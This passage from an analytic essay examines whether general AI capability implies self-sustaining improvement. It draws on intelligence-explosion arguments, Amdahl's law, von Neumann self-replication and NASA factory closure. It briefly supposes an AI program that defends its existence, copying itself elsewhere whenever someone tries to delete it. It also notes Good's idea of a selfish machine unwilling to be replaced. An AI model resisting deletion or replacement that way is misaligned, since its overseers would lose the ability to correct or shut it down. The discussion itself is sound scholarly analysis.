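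The most recent sceptical argument comes from the futurist Ramez Naam, who tries to measure the self-improvement loop as it is now. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but he doesn't expect runaway self-improvement soon. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

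His chart of the loop's strength cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. the return to research, which they put at about 1;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software improves, which they put at about 6.5.

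The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a one-point rise in the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive by 2026, which is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

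On these figures, the loop is at about 60% of the required strength, much closer than in Naam's estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In their model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would correspond to a productivity gain of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore depend on how much one trusts engineers' self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues also think the number is rising, so being below the threshold now is only weak evidence that the loop will still be below it next year.

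Naam also argues that there are no signs of acceleration, although METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Arguments based on the shape of a curve depend on the choice of measure. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. If it doubles every few months, a graph in hours curves sharply upwards, while a graph of its logarithm is a straight line. The Epoch index behaves more like the logarithm, so the same models can appear to accelerate on METR's chart and improve steadily on Epoch's. Walsh makes this point about intelligence in general, and Hutter gives an extreme example: if a chess program's intelligence I approaches a maximum of 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity for the same program.

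This objection applies less to the calculation of the loop's strength, because rescaling the index changes the second and third numbers in opposite directions and leaves their product unchanged. The calculation still depends on whether the index measures the abilities that matter for AI research. It also treats the three numbers as constant, which they probably aren't.

Acceleration could also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute, the total falls by almost half, and any further large reduction has to come from the other step. Some parts are also close to their limits. Code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Six months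 of spectacular acceleration could therefore be part of either an explosion or a spurt.

### Which meaning the definition needs

In ordinary English, a machine sustains its own improvement as long as it keeps improving, just as a business that grows by a smaller percentage each year still sustains its growth. The weakest of the three meanings fits the words best, provided that levelling off counts as stopping and that nobody expects the machine to break the laws of physics.

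It is also the least sensitive to how people measure ability. If a machine is better this year than last year, it is better on any scale that ranks the two versions in the same order. But switching from hours to the logarithm of hours can change whether its improvement is slowing down or speeding up. Whether improvement levels off also depends somewhat on the measure, as Hutter's chess program shows, so anyone applying the condition should name the measure in advance.

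Under the weakest meaning, even a machine in the bottom row of the table of doubling times would qualify, although it needs 50 years for a millionfold improvement and ordinary forecasting may be able to predict its progress. The condition is also hard to confirm. After three generations, nobody using noisy benchmarks could distinguish a chain with k = 0.95 and a ceiling, which gains 1, 0.95 and 0.90 doublings, from a chain with no ceiling that gains 1 doubling each time. In practice people would have to settle for something like "no levelling off over ten generations", and accept that improvement might slow in the eleventh.

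Requiring that improvement never slows would exclude the 50-year machine, but it would make the definition depend on whether r is at least 1, which can't be determined from current evidence. The requirement would also be oddly strict, because a machine whose doublings took 6 months, then 6.1, then 6.2 would fail it even while transforming everything around it.

Requiring the improvement to accelerate, so that each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, would bring the definition closest to Good's intelligence explosion and to what most people fear. But if the acceleration has to last forever, physical limits rule out every machine, and if it only has to last for a while, a short burst is enough. The requirement would also exclude a machine that doubled its ability every six months for ten years and ended up a million times better. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does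 it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right focus for discussions of AI safety. Two months earlier, introducing Naam's essay, he had remarked that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not it exploded. Requiring acceleration would exclude that AI if it didn't explode, so it is better to require only continued improvement and to report separately the doubling time and whether it is shrinking.

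## Improvement that does not need people

"Self-sustaining" can also mean that the improvement continues without human labour. This is separate from growth, since we can know how fast a machine is improving without knowing who does the work.

Suppose a person has to check each new generation of an AI system, and the machines' own work takes almost no time. Better tools halve the checking time with every generation, from ten days to five, then two and a half. Improvement speeds up, but every generation still needs the person. Now suppose a program on a solar-powered satellite tunes its own settings. It needs nobody, but it might find its last improvement within a month and stay at the same level for the next ten years.

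### What people supply

People now supply at least nine things to AI development: goals, the choice of experiments, judgement of results, data, chips, electricity, repairs, money and legal permission. Machines already do some of the work involved in several of these.

Only continuing human help counts as dependence. A model that learned from human writing has had an enormous amount of help, but this counts only if the next model needs new human writing. Likewise, machines don't depend on people for goals if people set a goal once and the machines pursue it for decades, but they do if people have to decide every few months what the next model should be good at.

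Most of the nine supplies fit into three loops, each containing the one before. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill draw similar distinctions between three types of intelligence explosion.

| Loop | What it produces | What people supply to it |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | Better models on existing hardware | Goals, choice of experiments, judgement of results, some of the data |
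| Chip design and manufacture | More and better chips | Chip designs, factory work, testing, repairs to the equipment |
| The whole industrial base | Whatever chip factories and data centres need, such as electricity, metals, buildings and spare parts | Much of the physical work, and the management |

Money and legal permission apply to every row, because a machine needs both at every level for as long as people own the factories and enforce the laws. It can't produce legal permission itself, so it has to get it from people or act without it.

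The software loop could become independent first. Imagine a laboratory whose machines do all the research, and suppose that chip deliveries stop. If 10% of its chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, it has 48% of them left after seven years. But if its software also becomes twice as efficient every year, the remaining chips do

0.48 × 2^7 ≈ 61 times

as much useful work as the full set did at the start. The laboratory could therefore manage without chipmakers for years, at least until the software gains ran out. It couldn't manage without electricity for a day. Whether an AI "needs people" depends partly on the period in question, because the same system might need power-station staff today, technicians this month and chipmakers only in several years.

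### Recursive AI and Self-Sustaining AI

In the paper that proposed the ten-part AGI test, Hendrycks and colleagues also define two kinds of AI that correspond roughly to independence in research and independence in staying alive:

- **Recursive AI** can independently carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development, and so create markedly more advanced AI systems without human input.
- **Self-Sustaining AI** can operate autonomously and indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

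They list these among the types of AI that could arrive either before or after AGI.

A system could be Recursive AI without being Self-Sustaining AI. It might design, train and test its successors without human researchers, in a data centre that a company pays for, and stop as soon as the company turned off the power. The reverse is possible too. A program might rent servers, earn the rent by translating documents, and copy itself elsewhere whenever somebody tried to delete it. If it could not do AI research, it could survive for decades with the same weights.

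A Self-Sustaining AI can still depend on people, because it can acquire resources by buying them. The translating program gets its money from human customers and its servers from human-run companies. If everyone stopped working, the program would soon stop too. A system that was both Recursive and Self-Sustaining could have the same weakness, since neither definition requires a machine to run its own power station or chip factory.

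The self-sustaining-improvement condition overlaps with both definitions but matches neither. It requires the research ability of Recursive AI, but an AI that produced one markedly better successor and then got stuck might count as Recursive AI and would still fail the condition. It also requires the machine to keep running, but not to defend its existence, because a machine that never resisted being switched off could go on improving for as long as people left it on.

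### How much the last human tasks slow things down

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines learn to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People do the rest at their old pace, so the project now takes ten days. The speed-up can't exceed tenfold as long as people still do those ten days of work. If people have only one day's work left, the limit is a hundredfold.

Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law. If h is the share of the original time that people still need, and the machines do everything else s times faster than before, then

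speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share of the work that machines do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times faster | Speed-up if machines are instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit from people |

If machines are ten times faster than people, automating the last 1% of the work raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10. If they are much faster, that last 1% adds more to the speed-up than all the earlier automation. A laboratory could therefore reasonably leave a few tasks to people today and find in a couple of years that those tasks determine its pace.

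The limit assumes that the shares refer to time and that the human part can't shrink. Automating 90% of the *tasks* might save much less than 90% of the time if the remaining tasks are the long ones. And if ten times as many people share the last ten days of checking, and the checking divides perfectly between them, it takes one day and the total speed-up is a hundredfold. A laboratory that has just automated most of its researchers' work might have the people to do this. But adding people doesn't speed up a decision that one person has to make or shorten a legally required waiting period.

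Automating most of a loop also doesn't make it nearly independent of people. If machines do 99.9% of the work and people do the remaining 0.1%, which is essential, the loop can run up to a thousand times faster, but it still stops if people stop doing their part.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Mathematicians and engineers were studying independence from people long before AI laboratories existed, because they wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, list several reasons people have given for thinking this impossible. One is that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to copy itself, and since the description would be part of the machine,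 it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

Von Neumann took the first objection seriously but thought that living things refuted it. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complex organisms from simpler ones. In his posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he uses "complication" to mean how difficult the things an object can do are, rather than how intricate it is. His threshold of complexity is a minimum level of complication, and the objection is right only about machines below it.

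His design for a self-reproducing machine answers the second objection as follows:

1. Part A builds any machine from a description of it.
2. Part B copies any description, without interpreting it.
3. Part C makes A build the machine that a description specifies, makes B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
4. The designer then gives the combination A + B + C a description of A + B + C.

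A builds a second A + B + C, B copies the description, and C puts the copy in the new machine. The offspring has everything its parent had and can repeat the process. Because B copies the description, the description only has to cover the three parts and not itself. This avoids an endless series of descriptions.

The description can also include an extra machine, F, which the parent builds along with its offspring. If an error changes the part of the description about F, the offspring can still reproduce, but it builds something other than F. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation. He did little work on whether a line of such machines would improve over time, and Freitas and Gilbreath describe that question as largely untouched.

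The design also leaves open where the parts come from. Von Neumann's machine floats in a container with a practically unlimited supply of them. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also warned that allowing the parts to be too complex defines the problem away. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. An AI agent that starts a copy of itself on a rented server is close to this, because people have already made the server, installed it and connected it to the grid.

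Von Neumann also noticed that machines depended on people for repairs. Engineers designed the computers of his time to stop at the first error, so that an operator could find the fault and fix it. An organism works around most of its errors and corrects some of them later. He thought that something as complex as an organism wouldn't run for a millisecond if every error had to be caught, explained and corrected. A research loop that pauses for an engineer whenever a training run crashes depends on people in the same way as the early computers, even if it is well above von Neumann's threshold.

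### NASA's self-replicating factory

In a 1980 study, NASA's team tried to address the half of the problem that von Neumann had left out. They considered landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Using only local materials, it would grow into a larger system that could make goods and build more factories. An ordinary automated factory would eventually wear out or become obsolete, and construction workers would have to go to the Moon to replace it, at great cost and some danger.

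The team's main design problem was closure. A system has complete closure if it can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs to operate and reproduce. A later engineering paper, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, makes explicit that this includes the tools for making the parts. Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether the system can make every kind of part, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. If it cannot do all three, the designer adds a machine to fill the gap, but the new machine's own parts may create new gaps.

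Whether this process ends depends on how many new parts each part requires, on average. If the number is 1 or more, the list of parts grows forever and complete closure is impossible. If it is below 1, the additions form a shrinking series. A design that starts with 1,000 parts, each of which brings in 0.9 new ones, ends with

1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000 parts.

If each part leads to 0.99 new parts, the system ends with 100,000 parts. The world economy shows that closure is possible on a large enough scale, because its machines, run by people, already make all its other machines. Nobody on the team knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

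The team also estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process in order to extract every chemical element it needed. They did this for three different mixes of elements:

| Mix of elements | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of product, for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of non-fuel materials that people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
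| United States industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. The rest takes much more soil because some elements are rare. Suppose a 1 kg machine is 99% iron and 1% a rare metal, and that 2 kg of soil contains enough iron but 2,000 kg is needed for the rare metal. The first 2 kg provides 99% of the machine, and the last 1% requires another 1,998 kg. The team concluded that complete closure was achievable in principle, but that it might well be cheaper to make 90–95% of a factory on the Moon and send the remaining items, which they called "vitamins", from Earth.

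Something similar probably holds for AI. Most of an industry might be fairly easy to automate and the rest extremely difficult. But a percentage of closure can be misleading, just like a percentage of automation. NASA's team used the Tukey ratio, the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate. Microelectronics weigh very little, so they are natural candidates for vitamins (parts brought in from outside). A factory that made everything except its chips could have a Tukey ratio close to zero and still be unable to build a working copy of itself.

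Even with complete closure, the lunar factory would take in sunlight and soil. It would be independent of people, but it would have closure only in surroundings with the right materials.

The factory also shows that a machine can reproduce without people and still need them to improve. In NASA's plan, later factories could be better than the first because people on Earth would redesign them by remote control. If people stopped doing this, the factories might keep copying the last design. By contrast, an AI laboratory with no human researchers can produce better designs but needs people to make the hardware.

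### A closure test that lasts a week

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) applies the idea of closure to AI agents. The scale goes from fixed automation at level 0 to "full AGI" at level 4. It combines scores on up to ten abilities, such as planning and memory, into an index. An agent must also pass two closure tests to reach the higher levels.

**Maintenance closure** tests whether the agent can keep working when its environment changes. Testers alter the layouts of the interfaces it uses and update its software libraries, and nobody may patch the agent. To reach level 2, which Chojecki calls "self-improving AI", the agent must keep at least 80% of its original index score for seven days.

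**Expansion closure** tests whether the agent can extend its abilities. It must discover, install and learn to use at least one new family of tools, and do significantly better on tasks that need them. Testers then disable the new tools. If the improvement doesn't disappear, something else caused it and the agent fails. They also compare the agent with a frozen copy, in case the tasks simply got easier. Chojecki illustrates this kind of correction with an agent whose score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The agent gets credit for

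(0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04.

These tests do measure one kind of independence, since software that nobody maintains tends to break and an agent that repairs itself needs fewer engineers. Their checks on what caused an improvement are also stricter than a before-and-after comparison.

But the maintenance test is short and lenient. An agent that lost a fifth of its remaining ability every week would pass in the first week, and after ten weeks it would have only 0.8^10 ≈ 11% left. Level 4 is better because it requires an agent to sustain both kinds of closure, but the scale's default thresholds don't include a period of years.

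The tests also leave out most of the supplies in the second and third loops. "Zero human patches" rules out engineers who fix the agent, but not technicians who look after its servers. An agent can pass the expansion test by installing a tool that people wrote. Physical ability is optional at levels 2, 3 and 4, so a system could qualify as full AGI, with both kinds of closure, and still need people for every physical repair. Chojecki counts resources, including the cost of computing and human operators' time in minutes, but adds them up in a single unit. A thousand dollars' worth of computing counts the same whether people or machines run the data centre.

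Chojecki's tests are therefore stronger evidence that the software is robust than that it can improve without people. A more direct test would remove one human contribution at a time and record how long the system kept improving. A laboratory could, for example, send its researchers home for six months. Removing a country's power-station staff would be too dangerous, but engineers could estimate the effect from fuel stocks and failure rates.

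### Bought chips, hired workers and a signature

For the self-sustaining-improvement condition, it seems best to require only that people do none of the research, and to report separately whether the machines also make their own chips and run their own industry. A laboratory with no human researchers could then meet the condition even if it bought its chips from factories that people run. Its closure would be 100% measured by research labour and close to zero measured by hardware. Requiring closure of the whole industrial base seems too strict, because any system that bought a single essential part from people would fail. People call an adult self-supporting even if the adult buys food from farmers, and research is the part of the process that makes the next system better.

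A claim that a machine can sustain its own improvement must also specify the machine's surroundings. Von Neumann insisted that it is meaningless to call a machine reliable or fast without saying where it has to operate, just as it is meaningless to ask how well a human would survive at the bottom of the ocean. The laboratory can sustain its improvement when people sell it chips and electricity. The claim that it could do so even if they refused is much stronger.

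An AI that pays people for physical work has more control than the laboratory. It may decide which servers to replace, hire the technicians and check their work. It still depends on people, because it can't replace all its technicians, even though it may be able to replace any one of them within a day. It also needs an income, and if its customers are people, it depends on them too. Such an AI meets the condition if it does all its own research, and it may be Self-Sustaining AI as well. But its workers can limit its speed. If every 20-day generation includes two days of human repairs, and the repairs can't overlap with the other work, faster research can speed the loop up by at most ten times.

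The hardest case to judge from outside is a loop in which a person only signs approvals. Chojecki's scale has a formula for this. It gives each change an autonomy score by averaging three numbers: whether the agent proposed the change, what share of the edits it made, and what share of the acceptance checks were automatic. If the agent does everything except the only check, which is a person's signature, the score is

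(1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67.

If there are also 99 automatic checks, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.99)/3 ≈ 0.997. The person does the same thing in both cases. The formula also gives the same score whether the person studies each change for a week or signs without reading.

The person's record of refusals is more informative. Suppose she has rejected 30 of the last 1,000 changes, and later tests show that most of the 30 would have damaged the system. She is supplying judgement, and the improvement might stall without her. If she has never rejected a change and never reads what she signs, she supplies only permission, and the machine may be able to keep improving without it.

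She may still have control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegating work from losing the means to take it back. People who delegate may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. If the machines really do stop when she withholds her signature, she can end the loop, yet it still meets the condition because it needs none of her work.

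## Whether either condition brings the other

Humans can do AI research, so a machine that can do anything humans can do should be able to do it too. If that were enough for the machine to keep making better versions of itself, general capability would imply self-sustaining improvement, and the definition wouldn't need to require self-sustaining improvement separately.

### Good's inference, step by step

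I. J. Good thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine could "unquestionably" set off an explosion of improvement. His argument from 1965 is very short and leaves several steps unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
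4. People designed the machine.
5. A designer that far surpasses people can design a better machine than any that people can design.
6. So the machine can design a machine better than itself.
7. The better machine also fits the description in step 1, so it can design a better one still, and so on.

Good gives steps 1, 2 and 6. Chalmers supplies the comparison with the human designers in steps 4 and 5, and Ord points out that Good also assumes step 7, that each new machine can repeat the process.

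The general-capability condition is weaker than step 1 because it requires the machine only to match people. A machine that just matches people is as good as they are at designing machines, and since people designed it, it can design a machine as good as itself. But step 5 needs a designer that is better than people, and without one, step 6 doesn't follow. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the machine will only ever produce its equal.

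The argument can be repaired by assuming that the machine is not the best one people could have built. If human engineers could have followed it with a better model a year later, a machine that matches them could do so too. The assumption seems fairly safe, since engineers have so far followed each generation of models with a better one. If the successor was also better than people at designing machines, Good's original argument could then apply.

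A few years earlier, Good (1959) had used a weaker premise in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. It requires only a machine that is "good enough", which people can then put to work designing an even better one, so it avoids any comparison with people. But "good enough" presumably means good enough to design a better machine, in which case the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

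The argument is also only about what the machine *could* do. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The condition of self-sustaining improvement also requires only the ability, so a machine that could keep improving but never did would still meet it.

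### One person or all of humanity

Step 4 has another problem, because the "people" who designed the machine worked as a group. No single person can build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). Suppose that building one takes 1,000 person-years. Someone with a 40-year career would get through 4% of the work, even if they could master every speciality involved. A machine that can do anything one person can do could therefore meet this reading of the general-capability condition and still be unable to build its own equal.

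The problem affects even Good's stronger premise, because he compares the machine with one person at a time ("any man however clever"). A sprinter who can beat each member of a relay team over 100 metres will usually lose to the team over 400. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly compare a modern research institution with a polymath. The institution can solve problems across several disciplines that no individual could. A machine that *far* surpasses every individual might also outperform groups, but Good's argument doesn't show that it would.

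Humanity as a whole does build frontier models. If "anything humans can do" means anything humanity can do together, the machine can therefore build its own equal, and there is a direct argument that it can go further:

1. Humanity can keep improving AI without levelling off.
2. The machine can do anything humanity can do.
3. So the machine can keep improving AI without levelling off.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is the condition that the machine can sustain its own improvement, since the AI being improved would be the machine's own successors. But the first premise is a claim about AI and the difficulty of research, which testing the machine could not establish. If human researchers would have got stuck after ten more generations, a machine that only matches them might get stuck there too. It would get past that point only if an earlier generation had become better at research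 than people.

This reading also has to specify which year's technology humans may use. Genewein and colleagues point out that humanity could in principle do anything a superintelligence can, by first building one and then using it. A machine would then have to be superintelligent from the start to match humanity. Their definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring the machine to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years using the technology of 2010. The general-capability condition could set a similar limit but require the machine only to match the experts.

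### Chalmers's route from human level upwards

Chalmers starts from a machine that is only as intelligent as an average human, and argues that it will lead to superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **Extension:** if there is, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
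- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, his version of superintelligence.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also has an exception for what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a war that destroys the necessary technology or a decision not to build the next system. The equivalence premise doesn't matter here, because we want to know what would follow if such a machine existed.

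Chalmers bases the extension premise on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He thinks that people will create human-level AI by such a method, and that improving it will produce AI+. Most software is extendible, but biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate emulation is only more like the original brain. Chalmers replies that researchers could run emulations faster, modify them and study them, which would probably help them find an extendible method.

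A newer version of the objection applies to today's models. They learn largely from what people have written, and this method might stop improving them once they reach the level of the writers. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and illustrate it with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Recent results rule out the crudest form of the barrier, in which models can only repeat what people already know. One example in their report is AI's discovery of faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. But matrix multiplication is a human concept, so finding a faster way to do it doesn't show that a model can invent concepts as new as Newton's.

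The extension premise, even if true, doesn't show that a human-level machine can improve itself. In Chalmers's argument, "we" can extend the method, so people could do all the work of getting from AI to AI+. The machine could meet the general-capability condition on the average-person reading while its human designers made every improvement.

Self-improvement enters with the amplification premise. Call the first AI+ system AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the later systems AI₂, AI₃ and so on. Chalmers assumes a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, then it can design a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and after n further generations the intelligence is

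1.1ⁿ × the intelligence of AI₁.

If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, reaching it takes 49 generations. The thesis therefore has to hold only for those 49 generations, and only for one kind of AI system.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns, like the halving gains in Walsh's example, perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what someone designs. He says that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average human would have designed nothing important. Diminishing returns are also central to Thorstad's case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

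The Turing example has no bearing on the proportionality thesis. It compares two designers at one moment in history, before anyone had built a modern computer, while the thesis is about what happens as each generation faces a harder design problem than the last.

Improvement can sustain itself even if the proportionality thesis is false. Researchers whose ability stays the same can keep making discoveries, as human researchers do, though perhaps more and more slowly. A human-level machine could sustain its improvement in the same way if it could do all the work of a laboratory and the discoveries didn't run out.

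### Copies, speed and shared memory

The machine may be able to do a laboratory's job even if it is no cleverer than one person, because it is software. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and list advantages it would have over a person. It could read several books in seconds. Faster chips would make it think faster, and it could have a much larger working memory. It could move to a new computer and so outlast the old one. People could copy it along with everything it had learned, and the copies could share their later experiences directly.

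Copying and speed could make up for the shortage of person-years. One machine working at human speed takes 1,000 years to do a job of 1,000 person-years. If the work divides perfectly, 1,000 copies can do it in a year, and 1,000 copies that each work ten times as fast can do it in about five weeks. Copying saves even more time in training. If a speciality takes five years to learn, 200 people need 1,000 years of training between them, but one copy could learn it and pass it on to the other 199.

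An AI workforce can also grow much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They think a company could start 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months, running 18 times as many copies would cost what running the original number did at the start.

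But more copies may not help if the problem is too hard for each of them. Suppose that a researcher has a 1% chance of finding the idea that a project needs. A hundred people with independent chances have a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance between them. If a hundred copies all think alike and would all fail for the same reason, their chance is still 1%. Real copies would be somewhere in between, because they can start from different instructions and learn different things. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups gain from specialisation as well as from dividing the work, and they leave open how far identical models can do the same. Hutter is more sceptical about groups in general, and sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome. He also separates intelligence from speed, noting that humans are more intelligent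 than dogs, not faster.

How much copying helps therefore depends on which humans the original matches. If it matches the best person in every field, its copies can staff a whole laboratory at the level of the world's leading specialists. That should be enough to do what human laboratories do, given enough chips for the experiments. If the original matches only a typical adult, a thousand copies may resemble a thousand typical adults, most of whom couldn't invent a better way to train a model however long they had. The copies might still invent one if typical adults can learn to be good AI researchers, because a single copy that learned could then be copied itself.

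A thousand copies can count as one machine if they divide up the work themselves. Human committees have to rely on slow speech, but Good expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine. He thought it would then be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

### Whether there is room above human level

All of this would achieve little if people were already close to the best that any intelligence can be, a possibility Rosenbloom (2023) takes seriously in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*. He treats every actual intelligence as an approximation to an ideal, which in the simplest case is an agent that always picks the best action given its sensations, memories and goals. His "intelligence singularity" requires a superhuman machine whose successors each improve on the last by a percentage that never falls. He isn't convinced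 there is room between people and the ideal for more than a few such steps.

Suppose that people score 50% of the ideal and each generation of machines is 10% better than the last. Seven generations take the score to

50% × 1.1⁷ ≈ 97%,

and an eighth improvement of the same size is impossible. A machine could match people at everything and still fail the self-sustaining-improvement condition, simply because there was hardly anything left to improve.

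A small gap in the score can still make a large practical difference. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake about 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that to about 90%. Hutter makes the related point that, among machines near the maximum of his own intelligence scale, a tiny advantage might still decide which one prevails, as a split second decides a race.

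There are also reasons to think that people are well below the ideal. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit recently. Good suggested, among other reasons why people aren't more intelligent, that a larger head might make them top-heavy and that smaller neurons might communicate too unreliably. If he was right, the limits come from human bodies, and machines don't share them. Computer programs surpassed Go players by a wide margin, even though people had studied the game for many centuries. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count. Good worried that machines might have a ceiling *below* the level of gifted people, but thought it "odds on" that they didn't.

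Rosenbloom's doubt is therefore not a strong reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. It is a better reason to expect their abilities to level off eventually, perhaps far above it. Machines could still become faster and cheaper after that, so whether they had stopped improving would depend on what people had agreed to measure.

### Starting with AI research and ending with everything else

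Conversely, a machine could in principle begin by improving itself and become general as a result. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system whose self-improvement increases its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. Such a system wouldn't need to match people at anything else. The definition of an intelligence explosion in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires AI to develop ever more advanced AI, eventually without people, but doesn't mention breadth of ability. The paper uses the name ASARA for AI systems that automate AI research and development.

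If an ASARA could do the whole job of designing, training and testing models without people, and as well as any laboratory, it would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, even if it couldn't tell a joke, follow a film or make a bed. Chalmers allows for this route, writing that it "need not start at the human level" as long as a less intelligent system can design a better one. He adds that it isn't obvious whether any such system exists. People may turn out to be the clearest example of something that can create intelligence greater than its own.

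Chalmers also gives a condition under which a self-improving ability would raise other abilities with it. Let G be the self-improving ability, such as skill at AI research, and let H be another ability, such as telling jokes. The condition is that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. A huge increase in research skill might make the jokes only slightly better, but if G grows without limit, H will still reach any given level.

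The general-capability condition allows no exceptions, so this must hold for every human ability, and it would fail if the system never gained one of them, however good the research became. Failure seems quite likely if the other abilities have to improve as a side effect, since designing better training methods doesn't obviously teach a system to make a bed. In Chalmers's more promising version, G only has to bring the ability to *create* systems with H. An AI researcher who can't paint may still be able to train a model that paints well. The ASARA could do the same for each ability it lacks, then combine the results into a single successor.

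For this to work, the ASARA needs research skill, examples or practice, and a way of telling good results from bad. A computer can check whether code runs, but it is harder to check whether a joke is funny or a patient feels comforted, and robots have to practise many physical skills in real time. Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody knows how to produce enough reliable feedback on general ability, especially above the human level, and that self-improvement might stall without it. They call this the "evaluation problem". The ASARA, or somebody in charge of it, also has to make abilities beyond research a goal, because a system that only tries to speed up its own research might never acquire them.

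Liu and colleagues list as an open question whether advances in AI research will lead to broader growth in ability. I expect the cognitive abilities to come fairly easily, because an AI that replaced every researcher in a laboratory would already have to plan, read, explain its results and learn new subjects. The physical abilities would probably take longer. But this is a guess about how abilities are related, and a machine could improve for a very long time without becoming general.

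### The four combinations

Each combination of the two conditions has at least one imaginable example:

| | Can sustain its own improvement | Can't sustain its own improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do anything humans can do** | A self-managing group of copies matches the best person in every field, including physical work. It runs its own AI laboratory, and each generation is better than the last, with no levelling off. | An emulation of a capable adult's brain controls a robot body. It can do whatever a typical adult can do, but it can't design a better brain, and neither could the original person. |
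| **Can't do everything humans can do** | A theorem prover trains each successor on the proofs that it has found, while a simple program checks them. The successors prove ever harder theorems, but none of them can hold a conversation. | The chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, and engineers make all the improvements to it. |

Like people, the emulation learns new things but levels off. It belongs in the top right only if general capability means matching a typical adult, and only while there are few copies of it. Some of a million copies might become excellent AI researchers, and if the copies could run a laboratory together, the group would move to the top left. If general capability instead means matching all of humanity, the emulation doesn't meet that condition, and the top right is empty unless AI reaches a point beyond which even humanity couldn't improve it.

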